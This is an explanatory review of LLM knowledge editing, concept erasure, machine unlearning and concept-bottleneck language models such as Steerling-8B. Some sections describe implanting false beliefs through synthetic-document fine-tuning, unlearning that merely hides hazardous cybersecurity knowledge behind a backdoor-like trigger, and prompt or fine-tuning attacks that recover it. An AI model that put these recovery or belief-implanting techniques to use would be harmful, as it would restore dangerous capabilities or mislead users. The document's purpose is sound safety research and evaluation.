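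ROME's choice of key may be one reason that edits fail to change implied facts. Suppose an engineer changes the capital of Texas to Houston, using a key taken from the word "Texas". The question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" doesn't mention Texas. The model may work out "Texas" only after the edited layer, and then the new value never enters the computation. Edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require separate edits. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) tests a more general explanation, that an edit also updates an implied fact when nearly the same weight changes would make both facts more probable.

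On RippleEdits, stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) goes further and trains models to reason step by step from edited facts. This gave better results than earlier editors on paraphrases and multi-step questions, but it requires additional training.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which may help with this problem. If the model writes "Dallas is in Texas", the word "Texas" is now in the text and can retrieve the edited value. But the extra steps also give the model more chances to recall the old fact. *CRANE* (2026) studied reasoning models that handle images as well as text and found that existing editing methods failed in three distinct ways. The standard measures missed these failures because they don't examine the reasoning, so *CRANE* uses a judging model to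 check the whole chain, including whether it uses the right intermediate entity.

### Damage from successive edits

Facts change, so a developer would want to keep editing the same model. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another in each of three models, then let the models answer freely. ROME scored 0.1% on all three, and MEMIT at most 0.2%. A fine-tuning method scored 23–53% but preserved at most about 20% of the answers to unrelated questions. In a smaller test with five batches of 20 edits, MEMIT's later batches were less successful and damaged the facts from earlier ones.

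AlphaEdit remains effective through more edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely reproduced its main scores after 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. After 5,000 edits, Llama 3 8B scored between 49% and 50% on new facts, paraphrases and neighbouring facts, which is what random probabilities would give. By 10,000 edits, its score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to about 0.1. Its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones also declined sharply after about 5,000 edits. GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, fell to 48% on new facts at 5,000 edits but scored 98% at 10,000. They could not tell whether this was a real recovery or a flaw in the evaluation.

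AlphaEdit does not work on every architecture. After 2,000 edits, it scored 99.8% on new facts in Qwen2.5-3B but only 48.9% in Phi-3 and 45.3% in Gemma-2. Gemma-2 may be resistant because it rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which would alter v*, the output calculated for the edit. Even where the scores were high, edited models often wrote incoherent text, though a fault in the published code may be partly responsible.

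Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, offer both an explanation and a remedy. They show that if each edit ignores the previous ones, the size of the weight matrix can grow in proportion to the number of edits. If each edit protects earlier keys, as AlphaEdit does, growth is at most logarithmic. Their own update has a fixed upper limit:

W_new = W_old + (v* − W_old k)kᵀA⁻¹

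Here A is K₀K₀ᵀ plus the sum of kkᵀ over every edit so far, including the new one, with old and new facts weighted equally. The method takes all keys and values from the original model, not the edited one, so the engineer has to keep the original. The result is the same as if MEMIT had written all the facts in a single batch, though this is exact only for edits to one layer, or to several layers with independent targets.

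In tests with one edit at a time, MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed on Llama 3 8B after about 2,000 edits. A new version of MEMIT still worked on Qwen3-8B after 10,000 edits.

| Measure | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 1,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact | 98.8 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 90.9 |
| Paraphrases | 54.4 | 49.0 | 89.1 | 84.5 |
| Unrelated prompts | 11.3 | 8.8 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
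| MMLU | 72.5 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 70.5 |

The model kept its general abilities, which is a large improvement. But on CounterFact, it failed to give about half of the new facts when prompts were reworded, even after only 1,000 edits. The very low scores on unrelated prompts are harder to interpret, because strict scoring can give unedited models low scores too. An unedited Llama 3 8B scored 35.7% on half of a similar test set and 0% on the other half under one scoring rule in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026).

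Other recent methods choose different layers for different facts. *HiEdit* (2026) gives examples of Llama 3 8B answering correctly after 20,000 edits, where AlphaEdit and other methods produced broken text or lost earlier facts. These few examples can't establish a success rate. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) selects layers with a statistical measure of dependence and reports gains of up to 14% in average accuracy over existing methods.

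### Where tracing points and where editing works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing is the best guide to which layer to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then used ROME to edit each fact at each of nine layers. For each edit, they measured the increase in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the maximum possible increase.

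At layer 6, where engineers normally apply ROME to this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase at every layer except the last, although tracing placed many facts well outside the layers engineers usually edit. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

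Meng and colleagues seemed to find the opposite because they averaged over many facts. On average, editing worked best in the middle layers, where tracing effects were also strongest. But a layer can be a good place to edit most facts without being where the model stores any particular one.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers contribute. Suppose several layers together add 3 to the score for "Seattle", and the edited MLP adds 5 to the score for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", but everything that used to produce "Seattle" is still in the weights. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that researchers have found where the model stores a fact, and it may not have repaired the stored concept. Overriding could also help explain the failures on implied facts, since a question that doesn't trigger the edited key would still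 get the old answer. Causal tracing remains useful for finding which activations carry information about the subject during a run, but their locations aren't necessarily the best places to edit.

ROME's change to a weight matrix is the product of one column and one row, so it leaves a recognisable pattern. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to identify the edited layer from this pattern.

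### Changing an answer or changing a belief

A person who comes to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F will set the oven differently, expect different burns and defend the number in an argument. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited models behave similarly. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods: AlphaEdit, a persuasive system prompt, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents such as invented news articles and textbook chapters. They then gave the model indirect tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and challenged it to reconsider.

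AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout, often implanting only one aspect or consequence of a fact. With the system prompt, the model applied the false fact in related tasks but often stopped asserting it under pressure. After fine-tuning on documents, the model applied most of the false facts in indirect tasks and kept asserting them through several rounds of debate with another model. In a separate test on the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning did not consistently weaken facts implanted this way.

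The method worked less well when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. One model was trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used this law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Probes trained to find implanted falsehoods also detected most of them, missing only the most plausible ones.

The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the method works with single-sentence facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted stories several paragraphs long, which they had to split into separate sentences for AlphaEdit. Fine-tuning on documents is also much less targeted than an edit. For each fact, they fine-tuned on 40,000 synthetic documents and the same number of ordinary web pages.

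The stories were long because a single sentence often leaves its consequences open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of the year might change, or something else might keep it the same. The equation for W′ contains one key and one value, so it cannot specify which. Slocum and colleagues decided such questions in advance by describing a world in which the false fact was true, then generated the training documents from that description.

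## Removing knowledge from a trained model

Editing a fact in a model changes its answer, but the old answer may still be in the weights. This hardly matters when the edit updates a prime minister's name, but it does when a developer wants to release a model that cannot help with a cyberattack or that no longer contains someone's private details.

People use "removal" for three different results. Suppose a model has learned that a certain chemist lives in Lyon, and the chemist asks the developer to delete this. The developer could train the model to decline questions about where the chemist lives, or alter the activations at one layer so that a probe there cannot find the city. The third result is that the model no longer contains the fact, and neither of these changes shows that. If it had lost the fact, rewording the question, changing the activations or briefly training the model on other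 facts would not bring it back.

### Hiding a concept from linear probes

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, derives an exact formula for the smallest change to a set of activations that hides a concept from linear probes, meaning that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess. It proves that a concept is hidden in this sense exactly when all classes, such as texts with and without the concept, have the same average activation.

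The proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score on that class's average activation. Classifiers are usually trained with a convex loss, for which the average loss over many scores is never lower than the loss at their average score. The classifier therefore can't have a lower average loss on the real activations than it would if each one were replaced by its class average. If the class averages are equal, these replacements are all identical, so the classifier can't do better than one that gives the same output for every input. If the averages differ, a classifier can lower the usual training loss by relying slightly on the difference.

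For a concept with two classes, LEACE makes the averages equal with

h′ = h − v · vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Here v is the difference between the class averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the activations vary together. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that directional ablation is the special case where μ is zero and Σ is the identity matrix.

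In other cases, Σ makes the edit smaller. Suppose v is (1, 0), μ is zero, and the two numbers in each activation each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Ablation would set the first number to zero. LEACE sets it to half the second number, which is the best linear estimate of the first number from the second. The second number has the same average in both classes, so a linear classifier can't use this estimate to detect the concept. The average squared change is 0.75, compared with 1 for ablation.

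Four activations are enough to show what LEACE can leave behind:

| Concept | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|
| Present | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Present | (2, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Absent | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Absent | (0, −2) | (1, −2) |

Both classes now have the average (1, 0). But the square of the second number is 1 when the concept is present and 4 when it is absent, so a non-linear classifier can still be right every time. Even a simple cut-off that answers "absent" whenever the second number is above 1.5 gets three of the four right. This is possible because the guarantee covers convex losses, not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes a similar exception for AUC, since a linear score can still rank the classes better than chance when their averages are equal.

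The later layers of a network are non-linear, so they might use whatever remains of a concept after linear erasure. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proposes a method with guarantees against non-linear classifiers and finds that earlier attempts offered only limited guarantees. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every non-linear classifier without damaging other information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

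LEACE works well within these limits. When researchers used it to remove gender from the vectors that BERT, an early language model, produced for short biographies, linear classifiers could predict the person's gender no better than guessing. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier correctly predicted their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier on the edited vectors. This may be because equal averages for women and men across all biographies don't guarantee equal averages within each profession.

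The same study erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models. It edited the layers in order, from first to last, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. In the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, erasing this information raised the prediction loss from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no measurable effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the information. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.16, probably because it also damaged other information, so it would have exaggerated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

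But LEACE changes only activations, so the weights still contain everything needed to compute the concept.

### Training a model to forget

Machine unlearning changes the weights. Most methods use a "forget set" of text about the unwanted topic and a "retain set" of ordinary text. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a widely used method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It trains a small part of the model to reduce

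L = E_forget‖h_new − c·u‖² + α E_retain‖h_new − h_old‖²

where u is a random direction, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets the importance of the retain set. The first term pushes the activations on forget text towards a meaningless vector. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text close to those of the original model.

A model can achieve a low value of this loss without losing any facts, by learning to recognise the topic and scramble its activations whenever the topic comes up. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) also criticises RMU for disturbing features indiscriminately, since dangerous and harmless knowledge can overlap.

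Other methods apply the training objective to the model's output. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, making the correct next tokens of the forget set less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of responses to avoid, and makes smaller updates once those responses have become unlikely.

Researchers usually test whether the removal worked with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so a model without the knowledge should score about 25%. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, should stay the same. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares a new method with RMU this way on two models. The new method lowered WMDP scores further and kept MMLU scores slightly higher.

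Tests that score a model's answers can't distinguish removed knowledge from suppressed knowledge. For example, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) evaluates SAE clamping as an unlearning method on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. Clamping can lower the model's score on these questions, but it leaves every fact in the weights.

### What neurons reveal about unlearned models

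In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models from which other researchers had tried to remove cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A Chinese news article from 凤凰网, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes the results in detail.

Some of the 23 models scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter from A to D. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Fourteen models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. These models could still recognise the right answer, although they had largely lost the ability to choose its letter.

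The researchers compared neurons before and after unlearning to find out how the methods lowered the scores. One group of methods had created something like a backdoor, in which cybersecurity text acted as the trigger and disrupted the model's later computations. This group included the methods that looked most successful on the usual test.

With gradient ascent, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and TAR (a method designed to resist tampering), the correct answer still emerged partway through the network, but the last layers suppressed it. Training caused this suppression by strengthening neurons that were already active on all kinds of text. Their activations were typically 3 to 50 times as high as before, and could be several hundred times as high with TAR.

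Two interventions support the conclusion that the knowledge was still there. In several models, resetting a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their original state moved some suppressed answers back into first place. Those neurons are unlikely to have stored all the missing knowledge, because in the companion study on how models recall facts, 15 of the 18 facts tested each required deleting between 44 and 273 neurons before the model lost them.

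The other intervention removed the common direction in which unlearning had shifted the models' activations on cybersecurity questions. In models trained with two methods called K-FADE and CUT, the correct answer then came first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%. A single direction can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the rest of the model must still have contained the knowledge.

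This result also affects how to interpret the nine models outside the group of 14. Before the direction was removed, the K-FADE and CUT models put the correct answer first less than half the time, which might have suggested that they had forgotten most of what they knew. The other models that did badly on the probability test may also have kept the knowledge in a form the test missed.

The work on facts helps explain why removing knowledge is difficult. Disabling the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude* made the model answer Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It had lost one fact but retained enough related information to give another famous Latin American writer. The same neuron can also contribute to both harmful and harmless topics. The "John" neuron, for example, helps recall both a password-cracking program and the author of a gospel.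 Deleting every neuron that contributes to a dangerous topic would therefore damage other knowledge too.

### How hidden knowledge comes back

Users can sometimes recover information a model has supposedly forgotten without access to its internals. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models could pass standard unlearning tests but still reveal the information when the researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), the researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests. Although this is the highest rate rather than the average, developers have to plan for the most successful attack.

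Brief further training often restores the knowledge too. If the training data contain the missing facts, this is weak evidence that unlearning hid the knowledge rather than removing it, because the model could have learned the facts again. To avoid this problem, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger in 2024 fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others that nobody could work out from the first group. For example, knowing some people's birthdays doesn't help anyone guess other people's. Accuracy on the untrained facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网. The fine-tuning data didn't contain those answers, so they must have survived in the weights.

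Hiding knowledge gives much less protection in an open model, because anyone who can download the weights can also fine-tune the model. It is more useful when a company runs the model itself and users can only send prompts, though the Microsoft results show that prompts can be enough to recover the knowledge.

### Keeping the knowledge out

A more durable approach is to filter documents on a dangerous topic out of the training data, so that the model never learns knowledge that would have to be hidden later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents filtering as a way to make open models resistant to tampering. However, a filtered model can still use information about the topic from a document that a user supplies. A developer who wants one version for vetted virologists and another for the public also has to train two models.

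Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method, developed with the company AE Studio, that avoids the second problem. Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) adds a separate group of neurons, or module, to every layer for each sensitive topic. When the model trains on virology text, it can use all its general knowledge to make predictions, but only the virology module's weights change. The new knowledge therefore collects in that module, which the developer can delete after training. With four modules, each present or absent, one training run produces 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

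The researchers tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Deleting a module removed the corresponding capability about as well as filtering the training data, without reducing general performance. The deletion also withstood an attacker's fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, whereas a little fine-tuning restored the knowledge after an ordinary unlearning method. GRAM matched filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and attacks required relatively more resources as the models grew.

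These results are preliminary. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could do real tasks, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model. Some dangerous capabilities may also be too entangled with general knowledge for either filtering or GRAM to separate. Both methods have to be in place before training, so neither can fix a model that was trained without it.

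### What would show that knowledge is gone

The best test of removal is to compare the unlearned model with one trained the same way but without data on the topic. The score expected from guessing, 25%, is a poor standard for the probability test, because a model trained without cybersecurity data could still use general knowledge to rule out some implausible answers. If the unlearned model identifies more correct answers than the comparison model does, some of the knowledge has probably survived.

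Attacks should also reveal no more knowledge in the unlearned model than in the comparison model. These attacks include reworded questions, non-linear probes at several layers, and resetting or removing suspicious parts of the network. Fine-tuning both models on the same related examples is a particularly useful check. If the unlearned model reaches a given score after 200 examples and the comparison model needs 10,000, the unlearned model almost certainly kept some of the knowledge. If both need about 10,000, that is much better evidence of removal than a low WMDP score, although a stronger attack could still find knowledge that these tests missed.

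Training a second frontier model just for this comparison would be too expensive. Developers can run the full test on small models, but they will usually have to infer from those results whether the knowledge is gone from the largest ones.

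## Language models built around named concepts

GRAM reserves neurons for sensitive topics before training starts. A developer can go further by choosing a list of named concepts in advance and training the model to use them in its predictions. People would then know each concept's name and location without having to search for them after training.

### Correcting a concept by hand

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020, for classifying images. One part of the network turns an input x into a list of concept values c, and a second part predicts the answer y from those values alone:

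x → c → y

The training data need labels for the concepts as well as the answers, and training reduces the errors in both.

Suppose a network decides whether a photograph shows a duck or a hawk. It uses two concept values between 0 and 1:

score = 3 × webbed feet − 2 × hooked beak − 0.5

A positive score means "duck". In one photograph of a duck, muddy water hides the feet, so the network gives "webbed feet" a value of 0.1. It gives "hooked beak" a value of 0.2. The score is −0.6, and the output is "hawk". A person who knows that the bird has webbed feet can set that value to 1, which raises the score to 2.1 and changes the output to "duck" without retraining.

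### Leakage and missing concepts

Such corrections are reliable only if each value represents only the concept it is named after. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) described concept leakage, in which a value also encodes other information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Suppose its value is 0.9 for sports articles about men and 0.7 for those about women. Both values strongly indicate sports, but 10 × sports − 8 equals 1 for the men and −1 for the women, so the second part of the network can still use gender. A person who "corrects" both values to 1 would make the network treat all these articles as if they were about men.

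Leakage happens because training also rewards correct answers. If gender helps to predict the answer, training can push the concept values to encode it. To prevent this, Koh and colleagues trained the second part on the true concept labels instead of the first part's predictions, so that it never learned to use extra information. But there are no true labels when the network is in use, so the second part has to work with imperfect predictions that it never saw in training.

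A fixed list of concepts also leaves out information. The network above cannot tell a duck from a goose, because both have webbed feet and no hooked beak. Later designs relaxed the bottleneck or added unlabelled concepts, which were penalized for repeating what the labelled ones encode. These changes recover the missing information but let predictions depend on features that nobody has named.

### The concept module in Steerling-8B

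Language involves far more concepts than bird photographs do. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released an 8-billion-parameter language model with about 33,000 labelled concepts, announced in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026). Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always predicting the next one. Its concept module comes after the last transformer layer and divides the final activation h into three parts:

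h = k + u + ε

The known part, k, is a sum of vectors for 33,732 labelled concepts, each scaled by an activation between 0 and 1. The discovered part, u, does the same for 101,196 concepts that the model forms without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever these two parts fail to rebuild. The model gets the score for a token y from the dot product with that token's vector w_y, so the score splits exactly into three contributions:

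score(y) = k·w_y + u·w_y + ε·w_y

For example, suppose h is (3, 2) and the vector for "doctor" is (1, 1). The known concept "medicine" has the vector (4, 0) and an activation of 0.5, so it contributes 2 to the score for "doctor". If the discovered part is (0, 1), it contributes 1. The residual is then (1, 1) and contributes 2, which brings the score to 5. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts per token, so a full explanation has at most 160 named contributions plus the residual.

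Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how the team names discovered concepts after training, as is also done for sparse autoencoder features. The team looks at the tokens that each concept's vector favours most and chooses a label that fits. The concepts include British spellings, words for "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode. Most discovered concepts scored around 0.20–0.30 on a coherence measure calculated from the model's representations, compared with 0.35–0.45 for known ones, although a judging model rated both groups about equally clear.

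An earlier version, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual, so every prediction had to go through the known and discovered concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, levelled off at about 31% without the residual, compared with 36% with it. Even 135,000 concepts were apparently too few, or too hard to learn, to replace the full activation.

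### Labels and training losses

Guide Labs found no existing concept list broad enough, so it built one with a system called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with about 14 million different tags. Atlas grouped these tags into concepts, and a smaller model then labelled all 11 billion passages in the training data. In a pilot study, people saw words typical of a concept and rated from 1 to 5 how well possible names fitted them. Names from Atlas averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar concepts 2.72.

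The model trains on four losses with equal weight. The first is the ordinary language-modelling loss for predicting masked tokens. The second compares the known concepts with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the model combines a concept's activations kₜ on the masked tokens into the probability that it appears at least once:

P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.93, so one strong activation is enough.

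The third loss trains the discovered concepts to rebuild what is left of h after subtracting the vectors of the labelled concepts. The fourth penalises linear correlation between the known and discovered parts. These last two losses adjust only the discovered concepts.

To limit leakage, Guide Labs used a softer version of Koh and colleagues' remedy. At first, the module always received the labelled concepts in place of its own predictions, but the share of the time it did so fell to half during pretraining. In a smaller experiment where the share fell to zero, general performance held up, but the match between concepts and their names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5 instead of reaching 3.7. Training on the labels therefore seems to keep concepts close to their names. But the experiment doesn't measure leakage directly, which would require checking whether the activation of "sports", for example,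 also predicts gender.

### Performance against similar models

Steerling-8B was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on 150 billion more with extra mathematics and code. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Llama 2 7B scored 48.2%, DeepSeek 7B 49.3%, Llama 3 8B 60.0%, LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model, 61.8%, and OLMo 2 7B 67.3%. According to Madsen and colleagues, the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, and Steerling came within about 10% of their average. The version of Steerling trained to follow instructions scored 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks, below both LLaDA (54.7%) and DeepSeek 7B (37.4%).

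These comparisons cannot isolate how much the concept module lowers performance, because the models also differ in data and training. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the module, in both diffusion and ordinary next-token versions. They conclude that the module lowers performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models get larger. One reason is that the concept list stays the same size while the rest of the model grows. The module accounts for about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

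The models with the module used between about 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a 30-fold range, and Steerling used about 250 times as many as the largest of them. Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling, which is fairly close to the actual loss of 2.72 over such a distance. But the estimate of how much the module worsens the loss at full size is still an extrapolation, since it depends on how well an 8-billion-parameter model without the module would have done.

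### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues also report that interpretability improves as models get larger and train longer. All four of their measures improved with more computation in both versions. The table gives the results for Steerling-8B.

| Measure | What it tests | After pretraining | After the extra 150 billion tokens | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
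| Concept loss (lower is better) | Whether known concepts match the labels | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Linear overlap between known and discovered parts | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (0–1) | Share of token scores from known and discovered concepts together | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Alignment (1–5) | Whether a concept's vector favours words that fit its name, according to a judging model | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

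Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models learned the labelled concepts more reliably and separated concepts more cleanly, while more data brought concepts closer to their human meanings.

A model can get a low concept loss without detecting much, because the loss is averaged over 33,732 concepts and nearly all of them are absent from any one passage. If a passage had 10 concepts and a model gave every concept the same probability, 10 in 33,732, its loss would be 0.0027. In February, Guide Labs published an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text, which is better evidence that the model recognises them. But Ismail and colleagues had found that a similar detection score stayed flat as models grew, which makes the improvement in concept loss less impressive.

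Concept contribution has a different weakness, which is that it adds up the absolute sizes of the contributions, so large ones that cancel out still count. If the known part adds 10 to a token's score, the discovered part subtracts 10 and the residual adds 1, the net score equals the residual's contribution, yet the measure attributes 20/21, or 95%, to the concepts. It also combines known and discovered concepts, so a concept contribution of 0.893 could be mostly due to concepts that had no name during training.

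Alignment is the most persuasive of the four for the smaller models, because none of their training losses rewards it directly. However, it tests only which words a concept would favour if active, not whether the concept is active at the right time.

### Steering and suppression

If the concepts are well named, an engineer should be able to steer the model with them without first searching for a direction. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A judging model gave each output up to 2 points for expressing the concept and up to 2 for quality. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

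Madsen and colleagues compared steering with prompting on 72 concepts, which Nguyen did not do. The table's combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two scores, and AxBench also uses a harmonic mean.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
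| After steering practice, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never activated in the module, however strongly the team added the concepts' vectors. Madsen and colleagues attributed this to the absence of added vectors during training, so they inserted four short phases into the later training. In these phases, they added concept vectors and rewarded the model for activating the concept and for favouring words typical of it. In a separate comparison, the phases raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19 and left benchmark results nearly unchanged.

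Steerling expresses a chosen concept more strongly when steered directly than when prompted, but prompting still gives better text. Sparse autoencoder features did worse than this on AxBench, although the two tests used different models and scoring rules. Steerling also did better partly because it was trained for this exact task.

The evidence on suppression is mostly examples. In one, Nguyen tried to stop the model from writing about landlord law as it continued a complaint about a security deposit, by removing the contribution of the concept "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations". Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes the same approach for harmful output, such as instructions for explosives. An engineer finds the concepts that contributed most to the output, then suppresses them.

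A concept's vector raises the scores of some words and lowers others, so subtracting it to suppress the concept can make unrelated words more likely. Subtracting the vector for "academic and commercial publishing", for example, did this to "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues instead lower the scores only of words the vector favours, and also steer the activations away from the concept. This makes suppression more precise, but words about publishing become rarer whether or not the concept had caused the model to write them.

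### Do the named concepts do the work?

A forum post with the same title as the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the named concepts affecting its decisions. It compares this training to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model on an interpretability tool's readings.

Part of Steerling's design answers this, because its known concepts, unlike a probe's reading, are terms in the sum that produces each token's score. If an engineer lowers "medicine" from 0.5 to 0 and holds the other parts fixed, the score for "doctor" must fall by 2. Ismail and colleagues also found that probes could detect concepts better from the concept part of their models than from the remainder, so the labelled information is at least concentrated in the part meant to hold it.

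But the residual weakens this answer, because it makes the three parts add up to h whatever the concept activations are. Suppose the module had wrongly given "medicine" an activation of 0.1 in the earlier example. Its contribution would be 0.4 instead of 2, the residual would contribute 3.6 instead of 2, and the score for "doctor" would still be 5. The exact sum is therefore not evidence that the labels are right or that the model needs them. Only training discourages the model from relying on the residual. It does this by randomly setting some of the residual to zero, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% later.

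In February, Guide Labs removed the residual from the finished model and reported only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is its best evidence that the model doesn't rely mainly on the residual. It is weaker evidence about how much the model relies on the named concepts, because the discovered concepts remained, and they were trained to reconstruct whatever the known ones missed. Removing the discovered concepts as well would be a harder test.

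The module's position after all the transformer layers also limits what it can explain. It can show that "Texas" or "capital cities" contributed to the answer "Austin", but not how earlier layers got from Dallas to Texas. Madsen and colleagues say that they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

The clearest way to test the objection would be to train one model with the real labels and an otherwise identical model with the labels shuffled among passages. If both had the same benchmark scores and concept contribution, those results would not be evidence that the named concepts matter. The next step would be to suppress individual concepts in both models. In the model with real labels, suppressing "medicine" should harm medical answers much more than it harms other answers, and much more than suppressing a random concept with an equally large contribution would. None of the design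 comparisons in the technical report shuffles the labels. Guide Labs released the model without its training code, which makes the experiment difficult for anyone else to run.

### An outside test

Outside researchers can still compare named and random concepts in the released model. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretability without actionability*, using 400 medical cases and asking the model to identify patients who needed urgent attention. They set the activations of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard to various levels.

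On the 132 hazardous cases written by a physician, the unedited model caught 47 and missed 85. The best setting of the hazard concepts corrected 17 of the misses but made the model miss 25 cases it had caught. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 misses and introduced 29, which was not a statistically significant difference from the best hazard setting. That setting switched the hazard concepts off, the opposite of what one would expect if they made the model give warnings.

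This is a bad result for correcting errors through named concepts, but the test has a serious weakness. The released model was not trained to follow instructions and could barely do the task. Across all 400 cases, it flagged 35% of hazardous patients and 30% of harmless ones. If it had answered the physician's cases again at random, flagging the same share as before, it would have corrected about 30 misses and made about 30 correct answers wrong. Editing random concepts gave a similar result, so many of the changed answers may have had little to do with which concepts the team edited.

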